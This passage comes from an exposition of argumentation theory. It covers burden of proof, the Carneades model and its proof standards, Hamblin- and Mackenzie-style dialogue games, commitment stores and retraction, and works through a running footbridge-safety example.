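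The shifting burden theory gives the right result when Ben asks what Ruiz examined. Ana is relying on an inspection, so she should know what it covered or be able to find out, and if she can't say, something is wrong with her argument. But the theory fails badly when Ben asks whether Ruiz is dishonest. Ana would have to show that Ruiz has never slanted a report, which nobody can show about anyone, so a critic could neutralise any expert just by asking the question. The backup evidence theory handles the dishonesty question well but the inspection question badly.

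Walton and Godden explain the difference by distinguishing questions that challenge an assumption the argument already depends on, such as that Ruiz looked at the bridge, from questions that make an allegation. An allegation is an assertion even when it is phrased as a question, so the person asking carries the usual burden of proof.

The same words can express a plain enquiry or an objection, though. When the town council argues that it must reopen the footbridge so that children can walk to school, someone may ask whether there is another way across the river. If this is a plain enquiry, a councillor can reply, "None that I can think of. Can you?" Godden and Walton count that as an adequate answer. The argument regains its standing, and the questioner now has to name another way across, such as a ferry. But if the questioner meant that there obviously is another way, the questioner had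 the burden of proof from the start. In both cases the questioner must show that an answer is inadequate, rather than the answerer having to show that it is adequate, which puts some limit on how long the questions can go on.

Pinto went further and held that critical questions have no force of their own and only tell a critic where to look for evidence. Godden and Walton accept that many questions work this way, but not all, because a proponent who can't say what her expert examined is in trouble even if no one has found evidence against her.

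Their account describes ordinary conversation well, but it is awkward as a rule for judging an argument because the burden of proof depends on how Ben meant his question. A council reading the minutes a month later would have to guess how he meant it. Gordon and colleagues avoid this problem by making the burden depend on what the question is about.

### Three kinds of premise

Their model is called Carneades, after a Greek sceptic who stressed plausible reasoning, and they have also written it as a computer program. It turns the critical questions into additional premises of the argument. There are three types:

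- An ordinary premise needs support from the beginning, whether or not anyone questions it.
- An assumption holds without support until someone questions it. After that the proponent has to support it.
- An exception is a circumstance that would defeat the argument. The argument is safe from it until the doubter supports it.

Gordon and colleagues sort the expert opinion scheme as follows, here with Ruiz filled in:

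| Statement | Type | Who has to produce evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruiz is an expert in bridge engineering | Ordinary premise | Ana, without being asked |
| Ruiz asserts that the bridge is safe | Ordinary premise | Ana, without being asked |
| Ruiz is a credible expert | Assumption | Ana, once Ben asks |
| Ruiz's statement rests on evidence | Assumption | Ana, once Ben asks |
| Ruiz is not reliable | Exception | Ben |
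| Other experts disagree | Exception | Ben |

They treat credibility and evidence as assumptions because experts are usually credible in their own field and usually have evidence for what they say. They treat unreliability and disagreement as exceptions because it is easier to produce one instance of an expert's unreliability than to prove that there has never been any.

Gordon and colleagues separate ordinary premises from assumptions because silence can have different effects in a dialogue. They say Bart Verheij, who works on logics for legal argument, overlooked this when he argued that a critical question about a premise is redundant because it only asks whether the premise is true. In their example from Dutch civil law, a plaintiff claims there is a contract because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. The argument is logically fine, but the court requires evidence of the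 offer and the acceptance even if the defendant says nothing. Once the plaintiff has brought witnesses, the court has to accept the claim if the defendant still says nothing. A logic that considers only which statements follow from which cannot represent this difference in the effect of silence.

So the model keeps a record of the status of each statement. A statement is *stated* when someone has used it in an argument, and *questioned* when someone has made an issue of it. It is *accepted* or *rejected* when someone has decided the matter, for example when the other party concedes it or a judge rules on it. To accept a statement is also to reject its denial. The status and the type together determine whether a premise holds:

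| Type | Stated | Questioned | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary premise | Holds only if acceptable | Holds only if acceptable | Holds | Fails |
| Assumption | Holds | Holds only if acceptable | Holds | Fails |
| Exception | Holds unless acceptable | Holds unless acceptable | Fails | Holds |

A statement is "acceptable" when the arguments so far meet its proof standard, which is the amount of proof it requires. The wording for exceptions is a little confusing, because an exception premise "holds" when nobody has established the exceptional circumstance, so the exception does not block the argument.

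An argument is applicable if and only if all its premises hold. (The 2007 paper uses "defensible" for this, and later work uses "applicable".) If any premise fails, the argument gives its conclusion no support.

These definitions refer to one another. Whether "the bridge is safe" is acceptable depends on which arguments are applicable. That depends on their premises, which may depend on whether other statements are acceptable. This process ends because the model doesn't allow a chain of arguments to lead back to its starting point. For example, Ana can't support Ruiz's expertise by arguing that the bridge Ruiz approved is safe. Gordon and colleagues prove that, with this restriction, the definitions always determine whether a statement is acceptable.

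### "Is Ruiz an expert on bridges?" and "Is Ruiz biased?"

Suppose the dispute uses the lowest proof standard, under which a statement needs only one applicable argument in its favour. Ana says that the bridge is safe because Ruiz says so. She supports both ordinary premises by showing Ben the signed report and Ruiz's entry in the register of bridge engineers. Both assumptions hold because nobody has questioned them, and there is no argument for either exception. Her argument is therefore applicable, which makes "the bridge is safe" acceptable.

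Ben asks, "Is Ruiz an expert on bridges?" His question changes the status of that premise from stated to questioned, but nothing else changes, because Ana had to support the premise anyway and the register does so. If she had not produced the register, her argument would have been inapplicable even before Ben asked.

Then Ben asks, "Is Ruiz biased?" If bias is a form of unreliability, it falls under an exception. The statement "Ruiz is not reliable" is now questioned, but there is no argument for it, so the exception does not apply and Ana's argument stands even if she declines to answer. Ben then produces an invoice showing that the builder pays Ruiz. This gives him an applicable argument that Ruiz is not reliable, so Ana's argument is no longer applicable. She can try to restore it by attacking Ben's argument, perhaps by showing that the invoice is for a different Ruiz.

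If Ben asks what Ruiz's statement rests on, Ana can no longer assume that Ruiz had evidence and has to show it. Ben needs no evidence to ask this, although he needed an invoice to back his question about bias. Ana fetches the inspection notes, but they cover the deck and not the foundations. They don't show that Ruiz had evidence about the whole bridge, so her argument that the whole bridge is safe fails.

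This outcome seems right in all three cases, and it doesn't depend on Ben's tone of voice. It also shows what is wrong with both simple theories, since each treats the question about the notes and the question about the money alike.

### How much proof is enough

One applicable argument is usually not enough, since there may be an equally good argument on the other side. Gordon and colleagues define three standards of proof that don't require numbers. A statement meets *scintilla of evidence* if at least one applicable argument supports it. It meets *best argument* if some applicable argument for it has priority, in a given ranking, over every applicable argument against it. It meets *dialectical validity* if at least one applicable argument supports it and none opposes it. A statement that meets one of these standards also meets those listed before it.

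A later version of Carneades gives each argument a numerical weight. Prakken and Sartor, in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, restate its standards. Let P be the weight of the heaviest applicable argument for a statement, and C the weight of the heaviest applicable argument against it, or zero if there is none. If at least one applicable argument supports the statement, then it meets

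- *preponderance of the evidence* if P > C;
- *clear and convincing evidence* if P > C, P > α and P − C > β;
- *beyond reasonable doubt* if it meets clear and convincing evidence and C < γ.

The thresholds α, β and γ are fixed in advance. α sets how strong the supporting argument must be, β how much stronger it must be than the opposing argument, and γ how weak the opposing argument must be. γ is there because a serious opposing argument leaves a reasonable doubt, however strong the supporting argument is.

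To see the standards at work, suppose that Ruiz goes back, inspects the foundations and again calls the bridge safe, and that the matter of the builder's money turns out to be a mistake. Ana's argument is applicable, and the council gives it a weight of 0.8. Ben brings an angler who says that one of the piers has begun to lean, and the council gives this argument for the opposite conclusion a weight of 0.3. The council has set α at 0.7, β at 0.4 and γ at 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.)

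| Proof standard | Is "the bridge is safe" acceptable? | Is "the bridge is unsafe" acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scintilla of evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Yes, as 0.8 > 0.3 | No |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Yes, as 0.8 > 0.7 and 0.8 − 0.3 > 0.4 | No |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No, as 0.3 is not below 0.2 | No |
| Dialectical validity | No, as the angler's argument is applicable | No |

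The arguments are the same in every row. Under the lowest standard both statements are acceptable, which is not a contradiction, because "acceptable" means only that there is enough support to justify a decision. Neither statement is acceptable under the two strictest standards, so the council needs to know which one required proof. If Ana has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the bridge is safe, it stays shut. If the bridge were already open and Ben had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it is unsafe, it would stay open on the same evidence.

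Dialectical validity and beyond reasonable doubt are separate standards, and neither implies the other. A weak argument that nobody opposes satisfies dialectical validity, but it may not meet the beyond-reasonable-doubt standard because its weight may be below α. An overwhelming argument with a trivial one against it can meet the beyond-reasonable-doubt standard without being dialectically valid.

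Courts change the standard during a single case, so lawyers distinguish two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on a point or lose it without further discussion. The burden of persuasion determines who loses the point if the evidence is not enough once it is all in. Gordon and colleagues illustrate both with a murder trial under Californian law. The defendant admits the killing and the malice but claims self-defence, which is an exception. A witness testifies that the victim attacked with a knife. This testimony is a scintilla of evidence, which meets the defendant's burden of production, so the murder charge is no longer acceptable. The prosecution then calls another witness, who says that the defendant had time to run away.

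Suppose the jury finds the two witnesses equally convincing. In a criminal trial, the murder charge fails, because the prosecution has to persuade the jury that the killing was not self-defence. In a civil suit over the same killing, the defendant would lose, because he would have to persuade the court that it was self-defence. Gordon and colleagues point to O. J. Simpson, who was found not guilty of murder in a criminal trial but later lost a civil case over the same killings.

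### Who sorts the questions

The 2007 paper calls the choice between treating a critical question as an assumption and treating it as an exception "a policy issue". The model determines the consequences of each option, but not which one to choose.

In the footbridge example, who has to prove what depends on whether bias is a matter of Ruiz's credibility, where Godden and Walton put it, or Ruiz's reliability, where it was placed above. Carneades treats credibility as an assumption, so if bias belongs there, Ben need only ask, and Ana has to show that Ruiz has no stake in the answer. It treats unreliability as an exception, so if bias belongs there instead, Ben has to find the invoice to prove it.

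Gordon and colleagues suggest that in such cases the burden of production should go to the party with better access to the evidence. This is a good principle, but it doesn't clearly support their own treatment of reliability. Ben can find one bad report by Ruiz more easily than Ana can prove that there are none. But Ruiz knows about any payments from the builder and can quickly disclose them, whereas Ben may never see the builder's accounts. Perhaps unreliability through carelessness should therefore be treated as an exception, and a financial interest as an assumption.

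Even the model's designers have not always sorted the questions the same way. In *The Carneades Argumentation Framework*, which presents an earlier version of the model, Gordon and Walton suggested that the credibility question is arguably redundant because the scheme's premises already cover it. Ana would then have to establish Ruiz's credibility without being asked, whereas in the 2007 version she has to do so only if Ben asks.

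Ana and Ben could argue about the sorting itself. Prakken, Reed and Walton designed a dialogue game in which the parties can dispute who has the burden of proof, and Gordon and colleagues suggest using its results as input to Carneades. However, someone must also bear the burden of proof in that dispute.

The problem is harder when the evidence on an exception is evenly balanced. Ben shows that the builder pays Ruiz. Ana shows that Ruiz has twice condemned bridges by the same builder. Suppose the council gives both arguments equal weight and requires a preponderance of the evidence. The claim "Ruiz is not reliable" is then not acceptable, so the exception does not apply and Ana's argument stands as if nobody had raised the matter. A cautious council would surely want the doubt to affect how it judges her argument.

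Prakken and Sartor make this objection with the example of self-defence. They say that someone using Carneades has to change the representation halfway through the dispute, replacing the exception "it was self-defence" with the ordinary premise "it was not self-defence" once the accused has produced some evidence. In the footbridge case, Ana's argument would acquire the ordinary premise "Ruiz is reliable", which fails on balanced evidence, so her argument would fail too. But this change creates a new difficulty, because Ana might answer Ben by showing that his invoice is a forgery, without proving that Ruiz is reliable. That ought to be a complete answer, yet her new premise would still lack support. For the murder trial, the 2007 paper instead gives self-defence a specially built standard, under which it is acceptable unless the best argument against it outweighs the best argument for it.

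Prakken and Sartor attribute the trouble to treating the burden and the standard as separate settings. The law first decides which side has to persuade the court of a point, and only then how strong the proof must be. They also distinguish two kinds of burden by what happens when the evidence falls short. Normally the statement remains unproved, but when the law has inverted the burden, the opposite statement counts as established. In Italy, for instance, a doctor sued for malpractice has to prove that there was no negligence, so the court treats the doctor as negligent if the evidence is balanced. A council could have a similar rule for experts paid by an interested party, and it would then have to treat Ruiz as unreliable when the evidence is balanced.

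### Where the weights come from

The weights in Carneades come from whoever judges the arguments. In a criminal trial this is the jury, and in the footbridge example it was the council. The model has no procedure for arriving at a weight such as 0.8 or for setting the thresholds. If the council had set γ at 0.35 instead of 0.2, the bridge would have been proved safe beyond reasonable doubt.

The earlier version gave each premise a whole-number weight from 0 to 10, because Gordon and Walton doubted that people could estimate weights more finely. An argument then took the weight of its lightest premise. This rule is close to the weakest-link rule that Hahn and Oaksford criticised, and it has a similar defect. An argument with five premises of weight 7 weighs as much as an argument with one such premise. If the weights behaved like probabilities of 0.7 and the premises were independent, the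 chance that all five were true would be only about 0.17.

Another defect is that preponderance compares only the heaviest argument on each side. Suppose a second engineer inspects the bridge independently of Ruiz and agrees, and the council gives this argument a weight of 0.8 as well. P is still 0.8, so the second inspection adds nothing, whereas in the Bayesian calculation a second favourable report raised the probability sharply. Gordon and Walton mention that the weights could be added instead, but then an engineer who merely copied Ruiz's report would count as much as one who inspected the bridge.

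*Formalizing Balancing Arguments* (Gordon and Walton, 2016) revised the model to deal with some of this. Each scheme now has its own weighing function, which calculates an argument's weight from the state of the whole dispute, including the other arguments on the same issue. In the paper's main example, a choice between a Porsche and a Volvo, the function adds up points for the properties that the buyer has established, such as price and safety, with more points for the properties that matter more. A premise can fail without destroying the argument, and the weight may even rise, as when a car described as fairly safe turns out to be very safe.

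That is an improvement for the footbridge, where the builder's money should make Ruiz's word count for somewhat less, but not nothing. But it leaves the problem to whoever writes the weighing functions. Gordon and Walton require only that an argument weigh nothing once someone has established an undercutter against it, and they concede that some functions the model allows may not be sensible. Selinger and Koszowy (2016), in *Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic*, would also revise how the model represents the audience and grades the acceptability of premises.

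Prakken and Sartor use the numbers only as shorthand for comparisons people already make, such as that one argument is much stronger than another. A council can often judge that the inspection is far better evidence than the angler's remark without agreeing on 0.8 and 0.3. This avoids false precision, but two councillors who disagree about whether the difference is large enough still have no way to settle it. If they used Bayes' theorem, they could at least look up how often Ruiz has called unsafe bridges safe.

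In Carneades, the status of every statement also depends on the parties. The assumption that Ruiz had evidence holds until Ben questions it. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out rules about who may speak, what they may say and when the exchange ends. If the council closes the discussion before Ben asks about the foundations, Ana's argument is still applicable.

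## The rules of a dialogue game and the record of commitments

Unlike Carneades, a dialogue game has rules about who may speak, what they may say and when the exchange ends. Each party also has a commitment store, a public record of the statements that others can hold that party to at a given point in the exchange.

Medieval scholars studied games of this kind, but the modern work starts with the chapter "Formal Dialectic" in Hamblin's *Fallacies*. His main new idea was the store, which lets the rules depend on what each party has said so far, so Ben, for example, cannot grant a premise and then ignore it.

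### The parts of a dialogue game

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the games for persuasion dialogue and describes them all in one format. Each game has two languages. The topic language contains the statements under discussion, such as "the bridge is safe", and the communication language contains the things a speaker can do with a statement, such as claiming it or taking it back. At least two participants take roles, usually proponent and opponent. A logic determines which statements contradict each other and which follow from others. Some games also have a context, a set of statements that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant laws in a court case.

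Most of the games use some version of the following six moves. In the table, p is any statement and S is a set of statements that someone offers as reasons.

| Move | What the speaker does | Usual replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim p | Asserts p | Why p, claim not-p, concede p | Adds p |
| Why p | Asks for reasons for p | p since S, retract p | None |
| p since S | Gives S as reasons for p | Why or concede, for each statement in S; in some games a counter-argument | Adds the statements in S |
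| Concede p | Admits p | None | Adds p |
| Retract p | Declares no commitment to p | None | Removes p if it is there |
| Question p | Asks whether the hearer thinks p is true | Claim p, claim not-p, retract p | None |

The protocol determines which moves are legal at each point. Given the list d of moves so far, it returns the set P(d) of legal next moves, and the dialogue ends when P(d) is empty. Separate rules determine whose turn it is and whether a turn consists of one move or several. Prakken treats strategy, or how to choose well among the legal moves, as a separate subject, much as the rules of chess are separate from advice on openings.

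It is hard to guarantee that a game will end. If Ana can always bring in a new premise, Ben can ask "why?" about each one forever. According to Prakken, proving that a game ends is generally possible only if the players must take their premises from a fixed stock. Some designers limit the number of turns.

Prakken distinguishes two ways of settling the outcome. In pure persuasion, only the parties' commitments matter. Ana wins if Ben concedes that the bridge is safe, and Ben wins if Ana retracts that claim. In what he calls conflict resolution, a party can lose without giving in, as when a court convicts a suspect who maintains his innocence. Ana and Ben are engaged in pure persuasion when they argue alone and in conflict resolution when they argue before the council. Some games calculate who is ahead after every move.

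### The footbridge dispute, move by move

Here is a short version of Ana and Ben's exchange under the rules in the table. "Safe" means that the bridge is safe, "report" that Ruiz calls it safe, "all parts" that Ruiz inspected every part of it, and "gap" that Ruiz did not look at the foundations.

| Move | Ana's store | Ben's store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ana claims "safe" | safe | empty |
| 2. Ben asks why "safe" | safe | empty |
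| 3. Ana argues "safe" since "report" and "all parts" | safe, report, all parts | empty |
| 4. Ben concedes "report" | safe, report, all parts | report |
| 5. Ben asks why "all parts" | safe, report, all parts | report |
| 6. Ana reads the inspection notes and retracts "all parts" | safe, report | report |
| 7. Ben questions "gap" | safe, report | report |
| 8. Ana claims "gap" | safe, report, gap | report |
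| 9. Ana retracts "safe" | report, gap | report |

Ben makes moves 4 and 5 in a single turn, and Ana does the same with moves 8 and 9. Her last move is a second reply to move 2. Her first reply has lost a premise, so she must either give a new argument, such as another engineer's report, or retract. Under the rules of pure persuasion, Ben has won. But "the bridge is unsafe" is in neither player's commitment store, and Ben only ever committed himself to the claim that Ruiz calls the bridge safe.

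In some games, move 3 would also commit Ana to the statement "if Ruiz inspected every part and calls the bridge safe, then it is safe". Ben could then accept both premises and ask her to defend the step from them to her conclusion.

Move 7 does not reply to anything Ana has just said. Prakken has designed games in which every move after the first must reply to an earlier one, which keeps the parties on topic. He admits that this rules out some good questioning. In his example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, and then whether the day fell in the summer holiday. When the witness answers yes to both, the prosecutor asks, "Aren't all students away during summer holiday?" The first two questions seem irrelevant until the prosecutor asks the third. A game that allows such questioning needs a free question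 move, which players can also use to wander off the subject.

### Hamblin's game

Hamblin called his main example a Why-Because System with Questions. Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, lists its five moves. A player can make a statement, declare "no commitment" to one, ask a question, ask "why?", or demand that the other player resolve a contradiction. The hearer concedes a statement by keeping quiet, so there is no separate move for conceding. In the rules as Wells and Reed (2012) set them out in *A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue*, any statement goes into both the speaker's and the hearer's commitment stores.

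So when Ana says that the bridge is safe, Ben is committed to it too. He can remove the commitment by saying "no commitment", and he may add "why?" in the same turn, which is the only exception to Hamblin's rule of one move per turn. But if Ben replies by talking about the ferry timetable, "the bridge is safe" stays in his store.

The rule saves time because nobody has to agree aloud to every uncontroversial remark. It also stops Ben from letting a premise pass and objecting ten moves later that he never accepted it, although he can still withdraw it openly. But a slow or polite listener takes on commitments without noticing.

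In Wells and Reed's version, a player asked "why p?" can deny p, declare no commitment to p, or offer a statement q together with "if q then p". (Walton's paper has "assert p" instead of "deny p", which would let Ana answer Ben by repeating herself.) These options resemble the burden of proof described earlier, since the player has to give a reason or back down.

Hamblin does not require the players to be consistent. A store may contain both p and not-p until the other player says "resolve p", and then its owner has to drop one of them. Hamblin wanted to model how Socrates used questions to lead people step by step into contradicting themselves. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, gives a comic example in which someone says that he never answers a question. Asked whether that is his answer to the question, he says it is, and then has to admit that he sometimes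 answers one.

The rules so far allow Ana to argue in a circle. Hamblin considered adding two optional rules that together would prevent this. The first lets Ben ask "why p?" only if Ana is committed to p and he is not. The second requires Ana to answer with statements to which both are already committed. Ana can then never offer p as a reason for itself, because her reasons must be in Ben's store and p is not. But Hamblin thought the rule about shared premises "unnecessarily strong". If Ben has not yet heard of the inspection, Ana could not mention it in reply to "why?" without first getting him to accept it.

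### How Mackenzie blocks begging the question

Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, built a game called DC that deals with circular arguments differently. He kept Hamblin's five kinds of move and the rule that statements enter both stores. His main change was to record challenges as well as statements. When Ben asks "why p?", p leaves his store and the challenge "why p?" goes into it. Ana may then withdraw p or answer with a statement that Ben has not challenged. If Ben's commitments already imply p, she may instead demand that he either accept p or give up one of those commitments.

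Suppose Ana defends the claim that the bridge is safe by saying that Ruiz's report is correct, and then defends the report by saying that the bridge is safe. The stores change as follows.

| Move | Ana's store | Ben's store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ana states "safe" | safe | safe |
| 2. Ben asks "why safe?" | safe | why safe? |
| 3. Ana states "correct report" | safe; correct report; if correct report then safe | why safe?; correct report; if correct report then safe |
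| 4. Ben asks "why correct report?" | safe; correct report; if correct report then safe | why safe?; why correct report?; if correct report then safe |
| 5. Ana tries to state "safe" | illegal move, no change | no change |

Move 5 is illegal because "why safe?" is still in Ben's store. Ana has to either give a reason he has not challenged, such as "Ruiz tested every pile", or withdraw her statement about the report.

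The rules also constrain Ben. After move 3 his store contains "correct report" and "if correct report then safe", which together imply that the bridge is safe. If he asked "why safe?" again, Ana could demand that he resolve the matter by accepting that the bridge is safe or withdrawing one of the two statements. He avoids this by challenging the report. Mackenzie counts only immediate consequences, so a player does not have to foresee everything that follows from a long chain of statements.

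Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003), in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, tested a slightly amended DC by having two computer programs, Simon and Chris, argue about capital punishment. The programs picked their moves at random, and a third program, the referee, rejected illegal ones. Yuan and colleagues read four of the transcripts and judged 19 of the 258 legal moves fallacious or otherwise faulty. They also thought the referee had been wrong in 24 of its 35 interventions.

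Many of the faults came from the rule that silence means assent. In one exchange, Simon said that capital punishment was acceptable, and Chris replied that it was not. Simon's statement was by then in Chris's store, so Simon could demand that Chris resolve the contradiction, although Chris had never contradicted himself. In another exchange, both "acceptable" and "not acceptable" were in both players' stores. DC forbids players to restate anything they are both committed to, so when Simon asked Chris for his opinion, the referee rejected both "yes" and "no", and Chris could only say he wasn't sure.

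The ban on begging the question also gave a wrong result. Chris gave a reason for a statement that Simon had challenged, and Simon did not challenge the reason. When Chris later used the statement to support something else, the referee stopped him because the old challenge was still on record. Mackenzie had noticed this problem himself, and in a later version he also allowed a player to use a challenged statement if it followed immediately from the challenger's own commitments. But this version still allowed players to use any statement not under challenge, and Yuan and colleagues found a case where Chris could have supported a premise with his own disputed thesis, only because Simon had not formally challenged the thesis.

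Their own game, DE, keeps the statements a player has made separate from those the player has merely not objected to. A player who answers a challenge must use a statement that the challenger accepts, is committed to by implication, or has not met before. In three DE transcripts, none of the eleven answers to challenges begged the question, and all three of the referee's objections to circular arguments were correct. False contradictions still occurred. The numbers are small, and the same people designed the game and judged the transcripts. Random players do have one advantage over human testers, because they try moves that no sensible person would think of.

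All these rules apply to statements as the players word them. Ana could still answer "why correct report?" with "nobody will come to harm on that bridge", which makes much the same claim as an earlier statement in different words. The rules exclude this answer only if the game's logic treats the two statements as equivalent.

Mackenzie's demand for resolution also makes no allowance for rules with exceptions, which presumptive arguments rely on. Caminada, in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*, imagines a person who predicts a lasting tax cut. An opponent gets this person to agree that the cut will cause a budget deficit, that the deficit will bring a fine from the European Union, and that the fine will leave no money for the tax cut. The person can naturally reply that deficits do not always lead to fines, since France and Germany also run deficits and are unlikely to be punished. In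 DC, "if there is a deficit, there will be a fine" has no exceptions, so someone committed to both the rule and the deficit must accept the fine or withdraw one of those two commitments. Caminada proposes a move meaning "but then you also hold that q", which the other party can answer by showing that this case is an exception.

Neither Hamblin's game nor Mackenzie's has a rule for ending or winning. Wells and Reed explain that both men built their games to study how particular fallacies arise, not to be played to a finish. The rules also do little to keep the players on one subject. Ana could say that the bridge is safe, Ben could reply that the ferry is slow, Ana could ask whether it will rain, and all three moves would be legal in DC.

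### The problem of retraction

In Hamblin's game, either player can withdraw any statement at any time. Suppose Ben grants that Ruiz is honest. Ana builds her argument on that, and when she reaches her conclusion, Ben says that perhaps Ruiz isn't so honest. She starts again from a different premise, and he withdraws that one as well. The record of his commitments stays accurate, but Ana can't rely on anything in it.

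A ban on retraction would be worse. Krabbe points out that a persuasion dialogue can succeed only if someone retracts something, either the proponent's claim or the opponent's doubt. Someone who discovers a contradiction in their own position also has to withdraw part of it. And a person who never retracts anything, even when faced with excellent arguments, is hardly reasonable. If the rules had held Ana to "Ruiz inspected every part" after she read the notes, she would have had to keep defending a statement she knew was false.

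Krabbe proposes different rules for different commitments, and would make retraction possible but "just a bit costly". He distinguishes assertions, which the speaker has to defend on request, from concessions, which the other side may use as premises but the speaker doesn't have to defend. If Ana asks Ben whether he agrees that Ruiz is honest, and he says yes, she can't then ask him to prove it, because he has only allowed her to use it as a premise.

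A party may retract an assertion without giving a reason, but a party who retracts the claim at issue loses the dialogue. Retracting a premise also removes the other premises of the same argument and any reasons given in support of it. Under this rule, when Ana withdrew "all parts" at move 6 of the first footbridge dialogue, "report" would have left her store as well, because both were premises of the same argument. If Ben had then kept attacking the report, he would have been attacking an argument she had already abandoned.

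A party can also give up the duty to defend a statement without retracting it. Ana might say, "I won't argue for that any more, but you may still use it against me." The games have no move for slightly weakening a claim, as people and language models do when they hedge instead of retracting.

Walton tried penalties instead. In one of his games, which Wells and Reed describe, a player may deny being committed to something that follows from their existing commitments, but risks losing all the points scored so far. The penalty discourages evasion without forbidding it, but how large it should be is unclear, since a heavy one would also discourage honest changes of mind.

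*Nevermind* (2024) instead treats a retraction as a proposal to return the conversation to an earlier state, and the hearer can reject it. This fits how people respond to a late retraction by saying "but you said so yourself". It also explains why late retractions are a burden, since both parties have to work out which later remarks still make sense. But if Ana could veto Ben's retractions, she could hold him to a concession he made by mistake.

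### A rigorous game inside a permissive one

In their 1995 book, Walton and Krabbe dealt with retraction by designing two persuasion games. The permissive game is for finding out what each party really thinks about a complicated issue, so retraction is fairly easy. The rigorous game, modelled on Paul Lorenzen's logic games, is for settling whether a particular statement follows from what someone has already granted. Its players have little or no freedom to retract, and a proponent who runs out of defences loses.

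They then put the rigorous game inside the permissive one. Suppose Ben has conceded that Ruiz is honest, that Ruiz inspected every part of the bridge, and that an honest engineer who has inspected every part of a bridge is right about it. Ana says it follows from these concessions and Ruiz's report that the bridge is safe, but Ben doesn't see why. They switch to the rigorous game, where his concessions stay fixed while they work out whether she is right. If she is, a rule of the permissive game applies when they return to it: someone whose commitments imply the other party's assertion must either concede the assertion or retract one of the commitments that imply it. Ben can still avoid conceding that the bridge is safe, perhaps by withdrawing his concession about honest engineers, but everyone can see what he had to give up.

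In the permissive game, retracting a statement is not enough if the rest of the store still implies it. Each player must also reply to every challenge and argument from the other's last turn. Prakken says that the game ends after a set number of turns, while Wells and Reed found no rule for ending it and added one that ends the game when a player withdraws their original thesis.

Some commitments in this game have not been voiced. Walton and Krabbe call them dark-side commitments. They are convictions that a person brings to the dialogue and may not be aware of, and others can only guess at them from the person's background and behaviour. Suppose Ben refuses to grant that an engineer's inspection is any evidence of safety, although he drives over inspected bridges every day. Ana can ask whether he is serious. If the statement is among his dark-side commitments, he has to concede it, and Krabbe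 suggests that he should not be able to retract it for the rest of the dialogue. Ana can then rely on that concession in her later arguments. Ben also comes to understand his own views better, which Krabbe counts as a benefit of such discussions even when they settle nothing.

But nobody can look in the dark-side store. Wells and Reed note that the game has no rule for how commitments get into it, and a referee who has only the transcript could not tell whether Ben's "yes, I'm serious" was legal. His driving suggests that he trusts inspections, but he may just have no other way to get to work. The idea is a good description of what a skilled questioner does, but it doesn't work well as a rule.

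Prakken found another problem when he tried to reconstruct an ordinary argument in the permissive game. The game's logic is deductive, and it has no move for a counter-argument. Ben could not produce the builder's invoice as an undercutter. He could only challenge the unstated premise that if Ruiz calls the bridge safe, then it is safe, and Ana would have to defend this premise even though Ben had offered no evidence against it. In Carneades, by contrast, Ben had to support the charge of bias before it had any effect. The moves a dialogue game allows can therefore change who has to prove what, even without an explicit rule about the burden of proof.

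### Why a commitment is not a belief

A defendant who knows that he is guilty can plead not guilty and argue for his innocence. He is then committed to his innocence without believing in it. People also often hold beliefs that they never commit to, as Ben may privately be sure that the bridge is dangerous and never say so. *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009) quotes Hamblin's description of the commitment store as "a kind of persona of beliefs", which he said need not match what the speaker really believes. Walton and Krabbe treat a commitment as an obligation to act in a certain way. By asserting that the bridge is safe, Ana takes on the duty to defend that statement if Ben asks, whether or not she believes it.

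Because the stores are public, a referee can decide whether a move is legal by reading the transcript, without guessing what anyone is thinking. The parties can also check each other's stores to settle disputes about who said what. And people can argue for positions they don't hold, as lawyers do for clients and as Ana might if the council asked her to make the best case for reopening.

The drawback is that insincerity breaks no rule. In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken says that players of his own game can lie and can avoid losing by continuing to attack. If Ana says that Ruiz tested every pile, knowing this is false, the statement enters her store like any other. Ben can ask for a reason, but she can make that up too. He may also concede because he is tired, and the game would record a successful persuasion even though he has not changed his mind.

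Some computer scientists have therefore written rules that refer to beliefs. In a game by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, which Prakken reviews, each player is a program with a fixed set of beliefs and a policy for using them. A "confident" program may assert anything for which it can construct an argument, while a "careful" one may do so only if it can't construct a stronger argument against the assertion. Similar policies govern what a program accepts. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud proved, among other things, that every dialogue in this game ends.

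These rules can have odd results, because the programs also reason from each other's public commitments. Suppose Ana and Ben are two such programs. Ana believes that Ruiz inspected every part of the bridge, and that if he did, the bridge is safe. Ben believes that Ruiz did not inspect every part, but has no argument that the bridge is unsafe. When Ana claims that the bridge is safe, her claim becomes a public commitment, so Ben can use it as a premise in the argument "the bridge is safe, therefore the bridge is safe". Since he has no argument for the opposite conclusion, the rules force him to concede. Ana never has to give her only real argument, even though Ben had a good answer to it.

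Prakken suggests letting each program reason only from its own beliefs and commitments, which would stop Ben from borrowing Ana's claim. But a rule about beliefs can be enforced only if someone can inspect them. A designer can inspect the beliefs of a simple program that stores them as a list of sentences, but the town council has no such access and has to judge Ana and Ben by what they have said.

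## Working out who is winning from the moves made

In Carneades, the council usually has to compare the weights of Ana's and Ben's arguments before it can tell who is ahead, but not always. If Ben has attacked Ana's only argument, Ana has attacked his attack, and Ben has no reply, then her argument survives whatever anyone thinks of the people involved. Computer scientists have worked out how to find which arguments survive among any number of them, and how to update the result while the parties are still talking.

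### Dung's argumentation frameworks

The standard method comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's 1995 paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung wanted to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His argumentation framework consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It ignores what the arguments are about, so one can draw the arguments as points and the attacks as arrows between them.

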